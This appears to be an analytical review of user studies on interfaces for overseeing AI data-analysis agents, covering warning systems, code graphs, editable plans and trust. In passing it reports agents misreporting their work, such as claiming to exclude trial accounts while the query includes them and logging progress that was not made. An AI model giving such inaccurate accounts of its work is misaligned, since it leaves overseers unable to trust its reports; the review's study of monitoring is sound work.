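With ten tasks per group, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the rise from 50% to 90% about one time in seven. MUSE saved a statistically significant amount of time compared with the plain log, but not compared with DiLLS.

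All seven failed tasks ran to the 30-minute limit, and all 23 successful ones ended sooner. The published results don't separate unfinished pipelines from faulty ones, so the success rate reflects both speed and error detection. Someone who needed 35 minutes to find and fix a fault would count as a failure, just like someone who never noticed it. Nobody stopped early with a pipeline that the researchers judged faulty, so the study has no clear case of a person accepting bad work.

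Chen and colleagues found no evidence that participants could reliably tell whether they had the weaker or the stronger model, which calibrated trust would require. The warnings would have helped them little, because Haiku, the weaker model, triggered 27% more than Opus (about 4.2 per task compared with 3.3), and each participant saw only one task with each model.

The study can't show how much the choice of model affected the results, because 12 of the 15 participants used Opus first. People succeeded on 13 of 15 tasks with Haiku and 10 of 15 with Opus, probably because most had practised by the time they used Haiku.

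### More repairs and more trust, but equal success

The most useful comparison in the experiment is between MUSE and DiLLS, because both groups saw warnings from the same detector. If the averages in the table are per person, MUSE users fixed about 14 of their 36 warnings and DiLLS users about 4 of their 39. The difference is statistically significant, and the repair buttons are the likely reason. One DiLLS user said the warnings gave some hints, but finding the source of an error still required going to the code editor.

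Yet the extra repairs did not lead to more successful tasks. DiLLS users left about 35 warnings unresolved, and nine of their ten pipelines still passed the researchers' inspection. Most of these warnings must therefore have concerned things that the researchers did not count as mistakes. Chen and colleagues don't report how many warnings were justified, so the detector's false alarm rate is unknown.

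The types of warning support this reading. Of the warnings, 56% were about code that used a column without first checking that it existed. If the column is missing, the program normally stops with an error, so a user whose code has run can reasonably ignore such a warning. Another 16% were about code that never checked for missing values, and 12% were about testing a model on a single split of the data when cross-validation would give a more reliable estimate.

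Participants acted mostly on warnings about method, such as the single split, which led to seven requests for a revision. Warnings about the meaning or structure of the data led to only two revisions and one question. Chen and colleagues think people respond to warnings that have an obvious remedy and don't act on those that call for deeper judgment. If so, the warnings had the least effect on problems where knowledge of the subject would help most.

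The researchers also caused the single-split problem themselves, by instructing the agent to use one split, which their detector then flagged. Participants were right to ask for a better test, but their response is weak evidence of how they would handle a fault that nobody had expected.

MUSE users reported much more trust in the system than either of the other groups. The choice of display accounted for 97% of the variation in these ratings, which is extremely high for a questionnaire. Some of the extra trust may have been justified, because these users had fixed more problems. But they ran the verification feature only five times in total, so most of their trust can't have come from their own checks. They also had the same success rate as the DiLLS group, who trusted the system far less.

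The figures for confidence in the final result are harder to interpret. The paper gives averages of 4.20, 2.60 and 5.80 out of 7 and reports that MUSE users were the most confident, so theirs must be 5.80. If the other two follow the usual order of the groups, people with the plain log averaged 4.20 and people with DiLLS 2.60. The group that succeeded nine times out of ten would then have been much less confident than the group that succeeded five times out of ten. Perhaps warnings make people doubt a result, and the doubt remains if they can't easily resolve it. One DiLLS user complained of having "no way to verify the results directly".

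### Faults that are not on the list

Chen and colleagues observed that the agents rarely made simple mistakes such as syntax errors, even with the weaker model. More often they made silent errors, which produce a complete and plausible result without any sign of failure. Warning systems are most valuable for catching these errors, but a system that checks for a list of errors will tend to find only the kinds its designers thought of.

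Two examples from *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) show the difference. In one, an agent reports leaving out trial accounts, but its database query includes them. MUSE's list covers this because the agent's actions don't match its stated plan. In the other, an agent selects patients by visit date when it should have used diagnosis date. If the agent's plan also mentions visit dates, the plan and the code agree, and no item on the list clearly applies.

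The list omits data leakage, which is a serious omission because the agent's fixed order of stages makes one kind of leak easy. The agent cleans and saves the whole table before splitting it into training and test data at the modelling stage. Suppose the training rows contain incomes of 20, 30 and a missing value, and the only test row contains 70. If the agent fills in the missing value with the column's average, it enters 40, although the training rows alone would give 25. Filled-in values also caused the leaks in three of the civil war studies described earlier.

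*SemPipes* (2026) reports leaks in pipelines from AIDE and CatDB, two systems that generate machine learning code, and gives three examples from each. Both systems tended to reproduce mistakes found in code on Kaggle, the competition website where Chen and colleagues got their tasks. The search for leaks was not exhaustive, so it doesn't show how common they are.

Adding leakage to the list would help with leaks visible in the code, such as filling in missing values before splitting the data. It would help less with the leaked drug column, because the code looks the same whether doctors prescribe the drug before or after the diagnosis.

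A list of warnings may also lead people to assume that the steps it doesn't flag are fine. MUSE users scrolled 61 times per task, compared with 147 times for people with the plain log. Chen and colleagues present this as a gain in efficiency, because users could go straight to the relevant part. But users would also scroll less if they had stopped reading the stages without warnings. Researchers could test this by planting some faults that the list covers and some that it doesn't, then checking whether people with warnings miss more of the uncovered faults than people without warnings.

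Even so, incomplete automated checks can still be useful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined the logs of agents that failed at various tasks. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Better monitoring could therefore have caught many of these errors. Stricter checks also don't necessarily leave users with fewer answers. With the checks Yan and colleagues built into RADAR, the number of tasks that ended without a result fell from 84 to 24.

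### DiLLS without the added warnings

Sheng and colleagues designed the original DiLLS for developers of systems in which a coordinating agent assigns work to several others. Its top layer shows each plan and whether its actions succeeded, failed or never started. The middle layer lists the steps within an action, and the bottom layer holds the log. The software fills in the upper layers by prompting the agents to assess their own progress.

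Twelve developers each diagnosed two failed runs, one with DiLLS and one with a chronological log, and had 20 minutes for each. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. Their confidence was 4.50 out of 5 with DiLLS and 3.42 with the log. DiLLS was especially helpful for finding bad plans and skipped actions, which are hard to see in a long log.

Sheng and colleagues had no answer key, so nobody knows how many of the reported failures were real. They point out that people agreed more when using DiLLS. Three people examined each case with each display, and all three found 58% of the failures with DiLLS but 20% with the log. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because three people who see the same "failed" label are likely to agree even if the label is wrong.

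Labels that record an agent's progress can be wrong. One participant noticed that the agents had recorded progress when they had only found an article's web address again and still had not extracted the information they needed. She found the error by opening the details and comparing them with the previous plan. Every case in the study ended in a wrong answer, so a false alarm rate can't be calculated.

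### A graph of the agent's code

A display can make the whole analysis easier to follow instead of flagging suspicious steps. *WaitGPT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) turns an agent's code into a graph that grows as the agent writes. Each box is a table, an operation (such as filtering or joining) or a result. Small grids move along the connecting lines to show the size of the table after each operation.

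In the researchers' invented example, a lecturer notices that a table has lost rows after a join. The duplicated order in the earlier shop example would instead add a row. With thousands of orders, that extra row would be invisible in the grid, but the user could click the join to see the exact counts.

Xie and colleagues tested the graph on 12 postgraduate students, who judged whether ten analyses were correct. Six were faulty and four were sound, so the study gives both a detection rate and a false alarm rate, which few studies of displays do. Each student had the graph for some analyses and only the commented code for others, with six students judging each analysis in each form.

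| The agent's mistake | Detected with the graph | Detected with code only |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted numbers that were stored as text | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Left out a grouping condition | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Left out a filter | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Did not remove duplicates (employee data) | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Did not remove duplicates (flight data) | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Combined values in the wrong way | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
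| All faulty analyses | 24 of 36 (67%) | 21 of 36 (58%) |
| Sound analyses wrongly rejected | 0 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

The overall gain is three detections out of 36, which could easily be chance, and all of it comes from one fault, the sorting mistake. Students detected 19 of the 30 other faults in both conditions. Sorting numbers as text puts 9 above 80, which is easy to see in the table itself. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to how quickly students could open the table from the graph.

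The graph gave no advantage when the agent had left something out. Four of the six faults were omissions, and students detected them in 14 of 24 cases with either display. In one, the question was about the highest-paid current employees, but the agent had not excluded people on leave. A graph of the code has a box for every operation the agent performed but none for an operation it omitted, so the user has to work out what is missing. Data leakage is often an omission too, as when an agent fails to remove a column or to keep a patient's records together.

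Ten of the 12 students nevertheless reported more confidence in the results when they had the graph. One said of professional-looking code, "This makes me lose caution for logical errors." A tidy graph could have the same effect, but the students raised only one false alarm in 48 judgments, which suggests that their main weakness was accepting faulty work, whichever display they used.

### Plans and assumptions that users can edit

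People may find an omission more easily if they see the agent's plan before it runs the code. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues built two systems that show the AI's assumptions and let users change them (*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, 2024). Phasewise lists the assumptions about every relevant column, then a plan for the whole analysis, then the code. Stepwise shows the assumptions and code for one small step at a time.

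Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python did two tasks on each of the two systems and two on an ordinary chat interface. The researchers altered the data so that the AI failed in all ten trial runs of every task. One task was to list popular Korean dramas with only one genre, and the AI counted "Unknown" as a genre. Participants knew that their job was to find and correct such mistakes. When they declared a task finished, the experimenter checked the result and gave a hint if a mistake remained.

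| System | Tasks declared finished with a mistake remaining |
|---|---|
| Chat | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| Phasewise | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| Stepwise | 8 of 36 (22%) |

These differences are in the right direction but far from significant (p = 0.61), and the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Across all three systems, people declared 31 of 108 analyses finished when the analyses still contained a mistake. That is a high rate of overreliance for experienced analysts who had been told to expect errors. Every analysis started with a mistake, so the experiment could not measure the false alarm rate.

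Participants felt more in control with the two new systems and found it easier to verify the results. One said that when the assumptions were fixed, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". Another noticed the "Unknown" genre in the column statistics that Phasewise displayed and immediately corrected the assumption. For a predictive model, it would be useful to display assumptions about when each column becomes available. A doctor could then reject the claim that a drug is known before the diagnosis. Kazemitabaar and colleagues did not test this kind of assumption.

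### Experiments from 2026

More recent displays are designed for agents that work for hours. *AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent's analysis as a storyline in which each column of data is a line running through the findings that depend on it. In principle, a user could follow a suspicious column's line to see which conclusions it affects. The user study measured participants' opinions. They gave the system 87 out of 100 on a standard usability scale and rated it well for monitoring and redirecting the agent.

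*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people understood what an agent had done. Eight participants answered questions about the agent's logs, including one from training an image classifier. With the new display, they took an average of 90 seconds per question and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing dashboard. One person's score of 50% pulled down the dashboard's average. The questions covered facts such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced, so a participant could answer them all correctly without noticing that the classifier was badly tested.

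AgentGUI also includes an automated manager, a language model that reviews an agent's work and sends it back if something is missing. In a test with small models that had to produce 15 files from a patient's records, a single review raised one model's completion rate from 44% to 78%. The scoring program checked only that the files existed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures quantity, so the agents may have completed more of the work without doing it correctly.

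*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) comes closer to measuring error detection. In three user studies, people missed errors when the display listed and summarised an agent's steps. Long lists overwhelmed them, and summaries could hide mistakes in how the agent had carried out a step. MUSE's upper levels carry the same risk. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a redesigned interface from this research improved people's confidence more than their accuracy. Many participants had a browser available and checked the agent by doing the task themselves, which gave them evidence from outside the agent's log. Someone who delegates hours of modelling to an agent is unlikely to redo that work.
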